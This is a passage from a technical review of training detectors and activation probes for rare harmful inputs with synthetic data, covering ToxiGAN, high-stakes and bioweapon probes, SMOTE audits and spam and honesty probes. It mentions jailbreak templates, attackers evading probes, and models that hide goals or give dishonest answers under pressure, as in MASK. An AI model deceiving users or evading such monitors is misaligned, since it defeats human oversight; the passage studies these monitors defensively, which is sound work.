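| Fault | Success alone | Coherence alone | Harmonic mean of success and coherence | Harmonic mean with n-gram diversity added |
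|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | −0.77 | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Sycophancy | −0.41 | −0.69 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Unfaithfulness | −0.57 | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.27 |
| Toxicity | −0.79 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.43 |

Detectors trained on steered text performed worse when the fault in the text was clearer, presumably because strong steering produces exaggerated and repetitive examples. Adding diversity to the harmonic mean made all its correlations with AUROC positive, but they remained weak. The highest correlation with any diversity measure was 0.49, which corresponds to about a quarter of the variation in AUROC. Coherence alone predicted AUROC much better for three faults, but for sycophancy, more coherent text went with a lower AUROC.

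Some of the heuristic's success may come from the rescaling. The steering strength with the lowest success gets S = 0, and the one with the lowest coherence gets C = 0, so H is zero for both. These are usually the weakest and strongest settings, so H tends to be highest in the middle of the range whatever the texts are like. The correlations were higher in the one-layer runs, between 0.62 and 0.65, but those runs covered only one fault and one method.

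### ToxiGAN

Li, Fillies and Paschke (2026), in *ToxiGAN*, avoid the refusal problem by using a language model only for harmless text. Small recurrent networks, one for each class of hate speech, write the toxic examples. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Each generator first learns to imitate the real posts of its class.
2. A small Llama model writes neutral posts in the manner of the data set, to serve as reference points.
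3. In odd rounds, the generators learn to lower the cosine similarity between their posts and the closest neutral reference, measured in a general text embedding.
4. In even rounds, they learn to raise the probability that a discriminator assigns to their posts being real members of the class.

The discriminator trains alongside them on real, generated and neutral posts. Li and colleagues alternate between the two goals because their losses differ in size and change at different rates, so one could easily outweigh the other in a weighted sum.

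They tested the method on four hate speech data sets from Twitter, Gab, Discord and Reddit. For each, they kept half of the labelled training data and replaced the rest with generated examples. They then fine-tuned two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, as detectors. The table gives macro-F1 averaged over the four data sets and five runs.

| Training data | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the labelled data | 53.2 | 55.2 |
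| With copied toxic posts | 53.6 | 55.6 |
| With back-translated posts | 54.7 | 56.3 |
| With posts by Mistral-7B, given five examples | 54.8 | 56.5 |
| With posts by GPT-4o | 53.2 | 55.6 |
| With ToxiGAN posts | 55.2 | 57.3 |
| With the real posts restored | 54.8 | 57.6 |

Detectors trained with ToxiGAN's posts scored about two points higher than those trained without extra examples, and 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than those trained with copied posts. The second comparison is more informative because copying posts works like giving their class more weight. ToxiGAN's lead over posts from Mistral-7B was only 0.4 to 0.8 points. GPT-4o's posts helped no more than copies, which Li and colleagues attribute to its safety training. On the Twitter data, BERT scored higher with back-translation (78.4) than with the restored real posts (76.0), so the restored posts aren't a true upper limit.

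Both new components contributed. Without the neutral posts, macro-F1 was 53.3 with BERT and 55.8 with RoBERTa, close to the result for copies. With the neutral posts but without the odd rounds, it was 54.4 and 56.4. ToxiGAN also improved two newer detectors on the Twitter data, ModernBERT by 1.2 points and DeBERTa-v3 by 1.6, but this test did not include a comparison with copying.

Many of ToxiGAN's posts are ungrammatical strings of words. Li and colleagues argue that these resemble real online abuse more closely than a chat model's tidy sentences. But a reviewer can hardly judge whether a garbled post belongs to its class, so the method loses one of the main advantages of generating text. The method also adds little outside knowledge about the toxic classes, because the language model writes only neutral posts. The generators have to learn each class from its real examples, and even the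 smallest class had about 58 posts in its training half.

ToxiGAN's clearer advantage is speed. It took about 13 hours to train and then wrote 16,000 posts in roughly a minute, while GPT-4o took 21 hours and cost $44.

### Learning the generator's style

When the harmful training examples are synthetic and the harmless ones are real, any feature typical of the generator's text, such as complete sentences or a certain length, predicts the label. A detector that learns these features will miss real harmful prompts and flag harmless ones that a user has drafted with a language model.

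A small example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that a latent space has one coordinate for harm and one for the generator's style, each with a variance of 1 within every group. The groups have these averages:

| Group | Harm | Style | Score with w = (2, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real harmless prompts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Real harmful prompts | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Synthetic harmful prompts | 2 | 4 | 20 |
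| Synthetic harmless prompts | 0 | 4 | 16 |

A mass-mean probe trained on real harmless and synthetic harmful prompts has w = (2, 4). Its AUROC is 0.999 on new prompts of the same two kinds. When the harmful prompts are real too, its AUROC is only 0.74, while a probe that ignored style would reach 0.92. The probe gives synthetic harmless prompts a much higher score than real harmful ones.

The developer can fix this by having the same generator write harmless prompts too. If both classes are synthetic, the difference between their averages is (2, 0), and the style cancels out. If the training set mixes real and synthetic prompts, the style cancels out only when synthetic prompts make up the same share of both classes. With ten real and 990 synthetic harmful prompts, the developer must also give synthetic prompts 99% of the total weight among the harmless ones.

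Matching doesn't help when the generator's style differs between the classes, for example if it uses more dramatic language when writing about something dangerous. A developer can check for both problems by running the detector on harmless texts from the generator. If the detector flags them more often than real harmless texts on similar subjects, it has probably learned the generator's style.

Deshpande and colleagues trained their detectors on synthetic positives and real negatives, so the detectors could have learned this shortcut. Steered responses varied in length with the strength of steering, and the instructions for prompted responses asked for at most two to five sentences, depending on the fault. Length could therefore have helped the detectors distinguish either kind from the real negatives. The researchers didn't measure how much this contributed to the gap between real and synthetic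 positives. They warn that detectors may overfit to changes in length and diversity, and recommend testing them on an independent collection of real harmful content before use.

### Probes for high-stakes conversations

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) generated both classes together. The researchers wanted to detect conversations in which a language model's output could have serious consequences, such as those about medical or investment decisions. This category is broader than harmful prompts because it includes many innocent requests.

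When they asked GPT-4o directly for high- and low-stakes prompts, the results relied too heavily on a few telltale words. They therefore split the work into stages:

1. GPT-4o wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, with the same subject, the same kind of user and a similar length.
2. For each pair, it wrote two prompts that were as similar as the situations allowed. The researchers varied the tone, length, format and language (English, French, German or Hindi) from pair to pair.
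3. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each prompt from 1 to 10 and its own confidence in the rating. The researchers discarded prompts with a rating from 4 to 7 or a confidence below 8.
4. They trained a bag-of-words classifier, which sees only which words a prompt contains, and removed prompts that contained the words it relied on most.

About 8,000 prompts remained. The bag-of-words classifier reached 88.9% accuracy on the training data by treating words such as "crisis" as signs of high stakes and "delightful" as signs of low stakes, so careful pairing alone had not stopped vocabulary from revealing the label.

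The probes used activations from a middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B. The test data came from six outside collections, including medical reports, social media posts about mental health and attempts to elicit harmful answers. Only one of the six was synthetic. GPT-4o labelled these texts too, and the researchers again dropped ambiguous cases and balanced the classes. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o's labels 86.7% of the time, and with one another 77.6% of the time.

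The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, about the same as that of language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters prompted or fine-tuned for the task. The probes used about a millionth of the computation. But at a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught about 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model. Real traffic would probably be harder to classify because it includes the ambiguous cases.

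To check for shortcuts, McKenzie and colleagues trained another classifier on word frequencies alone. It did much worse than the probe on the outside data, so the probe had learned more than vocabulary. Probes trained on one language, tone, length or format also lost little accuracy when tested on the others. That test can't reveal a dependence on GPT-4o's style, because GPT-4o wrote all the prompts. The outside data are a better test of that, but not of a dependence on GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes, because GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data.

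The probe still relied on some shortcuts after the filtering. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but not the same question without the word "emergency". Understated wording such as "minor wound" sometimes lowered the score when the situation was serious. Jokes sometimes lowered it too, as did placing a harmful request inside an ordinary one.

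A few real examples improved the probes considerably. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that 32 labelled examples from the target data raised average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 raised it above 0.97. Half of these examples were high-stakes. Probes trained first on synthetic data still did better than probes trained on the real examples alone. The advantage was very large with few real examples and remained visible with 256.

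### Anthropic's probes for biological weapons

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, trained probes at Anthropic to detect prompts that seek help with biological weapons. Models from the Claude 3.5 series wrote about 70,000 training prompts, half harmful and half harmless, based on a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. The method therefore did not depend on a collection of real attacks. The researchers then transformed the prompts, for example by translating them, encoding them or inserting them into known jailbreak templates.

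The same family of models wrote both classes, so a detector could not identify the harmful prompts by the models' general style. The study doesn't describe a filter for telltale words like the one McKenzie and colleagues used, and relies on varied transformations and demanding test data. About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts came from a fixed set of dangerous questions, some with transformations that didn't occur in training. Another 2,500 came from people who had tried to break an earlier safety system, and each had led to a harmful response. The harmless test prompts included many that only sound harmful.

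All the probes were penalised logistic regressions on the activations of a Claude 3 model, but they combined the tokens differently. A mean-token probe scores the average activation, which can hide a short dangerous passage in a long prompt. A second version learns from averages in the same way but scores every token in use. With s_t as the score of token t, it computes a running average

m_t = 0.5·s_t + 0.5·m_(t−1)

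and uses the highest value of m_t in the prompt. A few suspicious tokens in a row are then enough to raise the alarm. A third version adds a question at the end of the prompt about whether it contains harmful biological information, and uses the activation at the last token of that question.

Cunningham and colleagues measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) with the false positive rate on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. In ordinary AUROC, the two ranges together cover less than a tenth of the axis. On the logarithmic measure, the running-average and question probes performed about as well as a separate classifier that needs 2% of the main model's computation, or slightly better. The mean-token probe did worse than the smallest classifier tested, which needs 0.6% of the main model's computation. Retraining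 only the last layer of the main model matched a classifier that needs 25%.

Loss on synthetic data was a poor predictor of test performance. Classifiers that reused most of the large model had a much higher loss on the synthetic training distribution than fully trained models with the same test performance. Their loss was similar to that of much smaller models, which did far worse on the test data. Selecting a detector by its loss on held-out synthetic prompts could therefore lead to the wrong choice.

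The human attackers had targeted a different system and did not know about the probes. Cunningham and colleagues caution that an attacker who targets a probe directly may find weaknesses that this fixed test set doesn't reveal.

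## When does synthetic minority data add information?

SMOTE and most generators of latent vectors compute synthetic positives from the training set alone, so a classifier could in principle learn the same information without them. In *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid*, Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh (2026) extend this concern into a general argument against oversampling. They argue that synthetic examples are unnecessary where the classes separate, and that where the classes overlap, many of them fall in regions that belong to the majority class.

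### Two requirements

Let η(x) be the share of inputs with representation x that belong to the minority class. The validity of a generator G is the average of this share over the points it produces:

V(G) = E[ η(x_new) ]

If a generator produces three vectors at which 90%, 60% and 30% of real prompts are harmful, its validity is 60% and its invalidity is 40%.

The information gain compares a classifier trained with the synthetic examples to the best simple alternative:

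I(G) = score with synthetic examples − best score from no resampling, class weights or a tuned threshold

Both scores come from real test data withheld from the generator. Hassanat and colleagues accept a generator on a given data set only if its validity is close to 1 and its information gain is positive.

### A check that cannot fail

Researchers have often checked a synthetic positive by finding its nearest real neighbour in the training set and accepting the point if that neighbour is also a positive. But a SMOTE point lies on the line between two real positives, its parents, and both are still in the training set, so the nearest neighbour may be one of the parents.

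In the earlier example of 4,096 independent coordinates, each with a variance of 1, two harmful prompts have an expected squared distance of 8,192. A synthetic point halfway between them has a squared distance of 2,048 from each parent and about 6,144 from any other training prompt. Its nearest neighbour is therefore one of its parents, which are both harmful, so the point passes a nearest-neighbour check even if it lies among harmless prompts.

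A larger training set doesn't solve the problem, because the distances from a synthetic point to its parents and to other examples shrink at the same rate as the set grows. Hassanat and colleagues prove that the chance that the nearest example is a parent never falls below some positive constant.

Their replacement splits each class at random into two halves. The generator uses one half, and the check searches for each synthetic point's nearest neighbour only in the other, withheld half. As the withheld half grows, the share of synthetic points whose nearest neighbour is a negative approaches 1 − V(G).

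They tested this estimate on four data sets with plenty of positives, hiding most of the positives and later using the hidden ones to measure the true invalidity. Over 1,040 combinations of data set, method and imbalance ratio, the new estimate was off by 0.04 to 0.05 on average, depending on the data set. The old check was off by 0.13 to 0.59, and it was too low in at least 96% of the combinations on every data set. On a collection of diabetes records, 30 of 91 oversampling methods had an invalidity below 10% by the old check, but none did by the new one.

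One of the methods that failed, SMOTEFUNA, came from the same research group. It discards every candidate whose nearest real neighbour is a negative, so it is guaranteed to pass the old check perfectly. By the new check, its invalidity was 31% on the diabetes records and 49% on heart disease records.

### Real positives fail the same test

Hassanat and colleagues also ran the new check on real positives, as if a generator had produced them. The table compares the invalidity of these real positives with that of the median oversampling method.

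| Data set | Positives | Invalidity of real positives | Median invalidity of synthetic positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover | 805 | 25.1% | 21.6% |
| Traffic accidents | 1,856 | 83.6% | 84.5% |
| Heart disease | 557 | 79.4% | 78.8% |
| Diabetes | 268 | 51.0% | 49.3% |
| Deaths after lung surgery | 70 | 78.9% | 82.6% |
| Card fraud | 492 | 17.6% | 17.7% |

Real positives score so low because validity depends on how common the class is. As with calibration, a 99% probability of harm on balanced data falls to about 1% when only one prompt in 10,000 is harmful. Even a generator that draws from the true distribution of harmful prompts would then have a validity near zero.

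Hassanat and colleagues call the invalidity of a perfect generator the floor. With V∞ for its validity, they write

1 − V(G) = (1 − V∞) + (V∞ − V(G))

The first term depends only on the data, and the second on the method. In a simulation with two normally distributed classes, the floor rose from 0.33 at equal class sizes to 0.95 at an imbalance ratio of 100.

They conclude that no faithful generator can be valid where classes overlap. This follows from the definition of validity, but that definition seems too strict for a rare class. It would also reject a hundred newly collected real positives, which would plainly add information. It is fairer to compare synthetic positives with real ones, and the median method's invalidity is close to that of real positives on all six data sets. Similar averages don't prove that the synthetic points lie in the right places, but they do mean that high invalidity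 alone is no reason to reject those points, so the case against oversampling has to rest on information gain.

### A class weight plus a distortion

Hassanat and colleagues' second argument concerns what synthetic positives do to a model's probabilities. Let π₁ and π₀ be the shares of the two classes, and f₁(x) and f₀(x) the densities of their vectors. The odds that an input at x is positive are

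π₁f₁(x) / (π₀f₀(x))

Adding synthetic positives with density g and total weight w changes the odds to

(π₁f₁(x) + w·g(x)) / (π₀f₀(x))

Dividing the new odds by the old and taking the logarithm gives the shift in log-odds:

δ(x) = log( 1 + (w/π₁) · g(x)/f₁(x) )

If the generator reproduces the minority distribution exactly, g equals f₁ and the shift is log((π₁ + w)/π₁) for every x. This is the constant log-odds shift of a class weight. For any other generator, a second term appears:

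δ(x) = log( (π₁ + w)/π₁ ) + r(x)

r(x) = log[ (π₁f₁(x) + w·g(x)) / ((π₁ + w)·f₁(x)) ]

The distortion r(x) is positive where the generator produces too many points and negative where it produces too few. Suppose 2% of the training data are positive and synthetic examples with w = 0.96 balance the classes. The table shows four prompts, each with a true probability of 10%.

| Synthetic density relative to real density | Total shift | Distortion r(x) | Probability after training |
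|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as high | 4.57 | +0.68 | 92% |
| Equal | 3.89 | 0 | 84% |
| Half as high | 3.22 | −0.67 | 74% |
| Zero | 0 | −3.89 | 10% |

The four prompts are equally likely to be harmful, but the model now ranks the last one far below the others, and changing the threshold can't correct the ranking. SMOTE never places synthetic points beyond the outermost positives, so an unusual attack could easily be ranked too low in the same way.

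The predicted distortion also appears in trained models. Hassanat and colleagues adjusted the log-odds of logistic regressions by the best possible constant, chosen using the test labels. This returned models trained with class weights to the calibration of an uncorrected model, but 86% of the 386 models trained with oversampling remained worse calibrated.

However, the identity applies to a model that is flexible enough, and has enough data, to learn the odds exactly. A probe with ten positives does not meet these conditions, and most of its error comes from sampling error in w. Slightly misplaced synthetic points might still reduce the total error, much as a penalty on the weights adds a small bias but removes a larger variance, but only experiments can show whether they do.

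### Ninety-one methods

Hassanat and colleagues tested 91 oversampling methods and several deep generators on the six data sets above. They used logistic regression, XGBoost and LightGBM, which also combines many decision trees. They set the test data aside first and resampled only the training data. The table shows their results summed over the data sets.

| Classifier | Runs with a higher F1 than the best simple alternative | Largest gain in F1 | Runs with worse calibration |
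|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 96 of 530 (18%) | 0.107 | 93% |
| XGBoost | 95 of 511 (19%) | 0.069 | 70% |
| LightGBM (five data sets) | 60 of 435 (14%) | 0.049 | 58% |

The share with worse calibration is given as 77% to 93% in the paper's introduction, which doesn't match these totals. The harm also varied between data sets. On the traffic accident data, only 17 of 87 methods worsened LightGBM's calibration.

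A 95% confidence interval was computed for the largest gain from any method in each of the 17 combinations of data set and classifier. None of the intervals lay entirely above zero, but some test sets were too small to reveal even a large gain. The lung surgery test set contains about 21 deaths, and its interval for logistic regression ran from −0.045 to +0.194.

As in Elor and Averbuch-Elor's experiments, much of the apparent success of oversampling comes from using the default threshold of 0.5. On five of the data sets, the median change was +0.139 in F1 at that threshold and −0.005 in AUPRC. The Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, got worse in 90% of cases.

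For logistic regression, they also compared the ranking with that of the best simple alternative. Across 515 combinations of method and data set, the median change was −0.005 in AUPRC and −0.003 in AUROC. AUPRC rose by more than 0.02 in only 11 combinations, nine of them on the lung surgery data.

Hassanat and colleagues discount those nine because the model without resampling predicted survival for almost everyone in that data set. But AUPRC doesn't depend on the threshold, so such predictions needn't lower it. The lung surgery data also have the fewest positives of the six sets, so they are the closest to a harm detector's situation. The test set has 21 deaths, so the gains may well be noise, and most methods lowered AUPRC there. The audit can't rule out a benefit when positives are very scarce.

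The deep generators included a conditional variational autoencoder, several adversarial networks and a diffusion model for tabular data. On the forest data, where the classes are almost separable, the autoencoders had an invalidity of 10% to 13%, and SMOTE had 22%. But the best F1 with any deep generator was 0.948, compared with 0.950 for plain class weights. Where the classes overlapped strongly, the best deep generators had about the same invalidity as SMOTE.

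Hassanat and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation that kept the imbalance ratio at 20 and gradually moved the two classes apart. As the distance grew, the share of synthetic points that were invalid fell from 79% to 2%, and the F1 of a classifier trained without resampling rose to 1.0. Oversampling did not improve on the simple alternatives at any distance.

### What SMOTE converges to

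Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet (2026), in *Do we need rebalancing strategies?*, studied SMOTE with the number of neighbours K fixed at five. They proved that as the number of positives n grows, the distribution of the synthetic points approaches the true minority distribution, and each synthetic point approaches the positive it started from. Both results can hold because a very large sample represents its class well, and so does a set of near copies of that sample. In the identity above, g approaches f₁ and the distortion disappears, so with enough positives SMOTE becomes equivalent to a class weight.

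How many positives are enough depends on the dimension d. The typical distance between a synthetic point and its starting point is of order

(K/n)^(1/d)

In two dimensions, this factor falls from 0.1 with 500 positives to 0.01 with 50,000. In 4,096 dimensions, it is 0.9998 with ten positives and still 0.997 with a million. Activations have fewer effective dimensions than entries, but even with only 20 effective dimensions, a million positives would reduce the factor only to 0.54. The guarantee that SMOTE eventually reproduces the minority class is therefore of little practical use to someone developing a probe.

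Sakho and colleagues also showed that SMOTE produces very few points near the edge of the minority class's region. r(x) is strongly negative there, so oversampling helps least with the harmful prompts that least resemble the others.

Ahmad, Kalan and colleagues (2025), in *Concentration and excess risk bounds for imbalanced classification with synthetic oversampling*, derived a bound for a limited number of positives n₁. It covers the difference between a classifier's average loss on SMOTE points and its average loss on the true minority distribution. For suitable families of classifiers, and apart from logarithmic factors, the bound is of order

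1/√n₁ + (k/n₁)^(1/d)

plus terms that shrink as the number of synthetic points increases, where k is again the number of neighbours. Generating a million points instead of 1,740 reduces only those extra terms. The first term is the ordinary sampling error of a small class, which class weighting has too. The second is the price of interpolation. These are upper limits, so they don't prove that SMOTE does worse than class weights on any particular data set.

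A small k keeps the second term of the bound small, which Ahmad and colleagues take as support for the usual value of five. But according to Sakho and colleagues, a small k makes the synthetic points near copies of real ones when positives are plentiful, while a large k widens the empty zone at the edge of the class.

Ahmad and colleagues also studied adding random noise to copies of the positives. Tuning the amount of noise could help nearest-neighbour and kernel classifiers considerably, but it made less difference to logistic regression, the usual form of a probe.

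### Correcting the generator's bias

A developer can't measure how far synthetic positives differ from real ones when there are only ten real ones. Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias-Corrected Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Learning*, propose measuring the generator's error on the majority class instead, where real examples are plentiful. For a harm detector, their procedure would work as follows:

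1. Generate synthetic harmful examples from the real ones.
2. Set aside about as many harmless examples as there are harmful ones, and use the same generator to make synthetic harmless examples from them.
3. For each candidate classifier, subtract the average loss on the synthetic harmless examples from the average loss on the remaining real ones.
4. Add this difference to the candidate's average loss on the synthetic harmful examples.

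Suppose a candidate probe has an average loss of 0.30 on real harmless prompts and 0.22 on synthetic ones. The synthetic prompts are too easy by 0.08. If the probe's loss on synthetic harmful prompts is 0.25, that 0.08 should be added during training, giving 0.33. The difference varies from probe to probe, so the correction can change which probe has the lowest total loss.

The method assumes that the generator distorts the loss by a similar amount in both classes. This is plausible for the variance that SMOTE loses if harmful and harmless prompts vary to a similar extent. Lyu and colleagues report that the correction is most useful when the generator's distortion is considerable. However, it adds no information about the harmful class, so it can't correct for an unrepresentative sample. If all ten harmful prompts happen to come from one attacker, a random set of ten harmless prompts will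 not reveal it.

### Why published results look better

Intharah and colleagues collected 29 papers that report scores for both a newly proposed method and SMOTE. The new method won 79.0% of the 1,395 comparisons that had a winner. Of 69 studies that proposed a method, 68 reported that it was the best overall.

Several research practices favour the new methods. Intharah and colleagues examined the design of 71 studies, and in 35 of them researchers chose settings by looking at results on the evaluation data. Of the 71, only Yadav and Vijay (2025) compared their method with ordinary class weights. They were also the only ones to register their protocol in advance, and they found their method no better than class weights, copied positives or no resampling.

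The choice of measure also matters. These studies most often use G-mean, the square root of the product of recall and the share of negatives classified correctly. A classifier that catches 20% of positives and correctly classifies 99% of negatives has a G-mean of 0.44. If a lower threshold changes these figures to 80% and 85%, G-mean rises to 0.82, although the classifier still ranks the examples in the same order. Training on balanced classes lowers the threshold in the same way.

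In a benchmark by Intharah and colleagues, whether SMOTE helped depended heavily on the measure. They trained six classifiers on 106 data sets, with and without SMOTE. Classifiers trained with SMOTE scored higher in 83.5% of the 636 comparisons by G-mean, 61.8% by F1, 49.7% by AUROC and 34.3% by AUPRC.

There is independent evidence that synthetic minority data improves rankings, but mostly for weaker classifiers. According to the survey, Kovács (2019) tested 85 oversampling methods on 104 data sets. Plain SMOTE raised average AUROC from 0.857 to 0.900 for a support vector machine and from 0.812 to 0.881 for a decision tree. His benchmark did not include class weights or a strong tree ensemble. Elor and Averbuch-Elor tested strong ensembles and found that oversampling did not improve them.

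Sakho and colleagues compared ten rebalancing methods, including deep generators, on 13 data sets. On most of them, training without rebalancing was competitive, even with logistic regression. When they artificially increased the imbalance, one of their own variants of SMOTE gave promising results. This is another hint that oversampling may help when minority examples are extremely scarce.

Strong pretrained models seem to benefit even less. Intharah and colleagues tested TabPFN, a network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, on 38 classification tasks. Adding SMOTE lowered its AUROC by a median of 0.017 and its AUPRC by 0.032. There is little evidence on learned generators, although the survey's literature search found 561 papers that propose one, 418 of them published since 2023. The survey found no study that compares such generators with both SMOTE and no resampling on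 many data sets, using strong classifiers and measuring calibration.

### Inflated probabilities and inflated scores

Medical researchers have studied how oversampling affects predicted probabilities most closely, because doctors may act on a predicted risk. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh et al., 2022) found that logistic regressions trained with SMOTE or copied positives strongly overestimated the risk of the rare outcome. AUROC did not improve, and moving the decision threshold gave the same balance between missed cases and false alarms. Intharah and colleagues searched the medical literature for studies that measured calibration with and without oversampling. They found 14, of which nine reported worse calibration with oversampling, four reported no harm and one reported mixed effects.

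Inflated probabilities are a minor problem for a monitor that flags the top 1% of harmless traffic, because the developer sets the threshold on the scores themselves. They matter more if a second system uses them, for example to decide whether a person should read the conversation.

Some published gains come from mistakenly oversampling the whole data set before splitting it. SMOTE can then place a training point beside a positive that ends up in the test set. Copying positives causes a more direct leak. If a developer copies ten harmful prompts 175 times each and then splits the data at random, almost every harmful test prompt will also be in the training set. According to the survey, Vandewiele and colleagues (2021) found more than 20 studies of premature birth whose near-perfect scores collapsed when the data were split before oversampling.

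Intharah and colleagues checked how common this is in a random sample of papers that apply resampling to a practical problem. Of the 110 applications they could read in full, 46 had resampled before splitting the data. After adjusting for the different numbers of papers in each period, they estimate the share at 37% (95% interval 26% to 48%). Synthetic texts can leak in the same way. If a language model paraphrases all ten harmful prompts before the developer sets three aside for testing, the training set will contain reworded versions of the test prompts.

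### Outside knowledge

The audit by Hassanat and colleagues is a preprint from one research group and uses only tabular data. The largest of its six main data sets has 212 features. Intharah and colleagues also limit their advice to tabular data and say that text and learned representations need a different kind of evidence. The best-known gains on frozen representations are for ship images, and they come from a study that did not compare synthetic examples with class weights or a tuned threshold.

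The validity estimate is unreliable when dimensions far outnumber examples. When Hassanat and colleagues tried it on 100 speech recordings with 589 features each, its ranking of the methods had a correlation of only 0.22 with the true ranking. It also overstates invalidity when few positives are withheld. With 35 withheld, it overstated the invalidity of real positives in the diabetes data by 0.28.

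A probe with ten positives has both problems. Splitting the running example in half leaves five harmful and 875 harmless prompts as neighbours. With the class means 4 units apart, a harmless neighbour is on average only 16 units of squared distance further away than a harmful one, while these distances typically vary by more than 100. About 99% of harmful vectors, real or synthetic, will therefore have a harmless nearest neighbour, even though the ideal linear probe catches 95% of harmful prompts in this example. Every generator would fail the check, so a developer can measure only information gain.

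Hassanat and colleagues say that synthetic data can add information only if the generator draws on something the training sample lacks, such as auxiliary data, a model of how the positives arise, or well-founded prior knowledge. A language model that writes new harmful prompts has such a source, but SMOTE and a diffusion model trained only on that sample's vectors do not.

If the real positives cover only part of the class, the best generator overrepresents the part they miss. Suppose that half of all harmful prompts concern cyberattacks and half concern fraud, but all the real positives concern cyberattacks. If a developer adds synthetic positives with the same total weight as the real ones, split equally between the two subjects, fraud still makes up only a quarter of the positives. If all the synthetic positives concern fraud, the training set has the correct proportions. Under the identity,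 this departure from a class weight would be a distortion if the real sample were representative, but here it corrects an error in the sample.

This works only if the outside knowledge is accurate. The fraud prompts a language model generates may differ from those fraudsters write, and their style may reveal that they are synthetic. Hassanat and colleagues ask for a ranking gain over the best simple alternative, consistent across random seeds and classifiers. For a probe, the developer would need to train one version on the real positives with a well-chosen class weight and another with the synthetic prompts added. The developer would then compare their recall, at the same false positive rate, on real harmful prompts that neither the probe nor the generator has seen.

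## Do synthetic examples improve detection of rare harmful inputs?

Only one published study seems to come close to the comparison a probe developer needs, and it did not test detection of harmful prompts. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes on one to ten real positives, with and without extra positives written by a language model. They wanted to detect models that hide their goals from users and misbehave only rarely. Few confirmed examples of that exist, so they used spam and dishonest answers as substitutes.

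### Spam emails and dishonest answers

The spam probes used activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B as it processed emails from the Enron collection, with 1,750 legitimate emails as negatives. Tyagi and Heimersheim also tested these probes on text messages to see whether they worked on another kind of spam.

The honesty task used Llama-3.3-70B and MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The model first answers neutral questions, such as when the Eiffel Tower was completed. A later prompt might add that the user's boss says 1905 and that the assistant must agree. An answer is dishonest if the model answered the neutral question correctly but now gives the false date. This task had 340 negatives.

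The study compared 13 probes of four types:

- A linear probe is a logistic regression on one vector per text.
- A sparse-autoencoder probe is a logistic regression on the 1,024 latents whose averages differ most between the classes.
- A cosine probe computes the average vector of each class. It scores a text by its cosine with the positive average minus its cosine with the negative average.
- An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token.

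The first three types each came in four versions, with different ways of combining a text's tokens into one vector. Every probe was trained twice on the same positives, once with all available negatives and once with only as many negatives as positives. The table shows the gain from the extra negatives, averaged over the five probes with the highest AUROC at one to ten positives.

| Test data | Positives | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at a 1% false positive rate |
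|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Enron emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| MASK | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| SMS | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| SMS | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

With up to ten positives, the AUROC gains are close to the 0.06 that the earlier calculation with class means gave for ten positives. A developer who balances the classes by discarding negatives would therefore lose useful information. The benefit did not clearly extend to text messages, where recall fell even with very few positives. One possible reason is that the extra emails show how legitimate emails vary, which may be of little use for classifying text messages.

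The comparison also changed the strength of the penalty relative to the loss. The linear probes used a fixed penalty and class weights that keep the total weight equal to the number of training examples. That total is 20 with ten examples of each class and 1,760 with all the negatives included, so the penalty was relatively 88 times weaker in the larger set, which could explain some of the gain. Tyagi and Heimersheim also tuned the penalty by cross-validation, but on a separate pool of labelled examples that a developer with ten positives would not have.

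### What a language model's spam added

To create more positives for the spam task, Tyagi and Heimersheim used GPT-4o-mini as follows:

1. Draw between one and ten real spam emails at random.
2. Show the model these emails and any synthetic ones it has already written. Ask for up to five more that are realistic, differ in structure and do more than replace keywords.
3. Reject the batch if it has the wrong number of emails or if any email exactly repeats another, ignoring capital letters.
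4. Continue until the total, including the real emails, reaches a chosen multiple of the original number.

Twofold upsampling adds one synthetic email for each real one. For the five best probes, it raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall at a 1% false positive rate by 0.104, roughly as much as doubling the number of real positives. Averaged over all 13 probes, threefold upsampling worked best. Tenfold and twentyfold upsampling did worse, especially when there were very few real emails.

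This result is more informative than most comparisons of oversampling because of the class weights. In the linear and sparse-autoencoder probes, spam had half of the total weight with or without synthetic emails, so copying every real email would have changed almost nothing. Any gain in these probes must therefore come from the content of the new emails. However, the published average covers five probes, some of which may be of other types.

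A simple calculation shows why a small amount of upsampling can work best. Let n be the number of real positives, u the upsampling factor and T the trace of the class's covariance matrix. Suppose that the synthetic positives vary independently and as much as real ones, but that their mean lies a distance b from the true class mean. The expected squared error of the combined average is then

T/(u·n) + (1 − 1/u)²·b²

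The first term is sampling error, which shrinks as u grows. The second term comes from the difference between synthetic and real emails, and it grows with u because synthetic emails make up more of the class. The table uses ten real positives and the earlier example of 4,096 coordinates with a variance of 1.

| Training positives | Error if b² = 0 | Error if b² = 400 | Error if b² = 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
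| Real only | 410 | 410 | 410 |
| Twofold | 205 | 305 | 405 |
| Threefold | 137 | 314 | 492 |
| Tenfold | 41 | 365 | 689 |
| Twentyfold | 20 | 381 | 742 |

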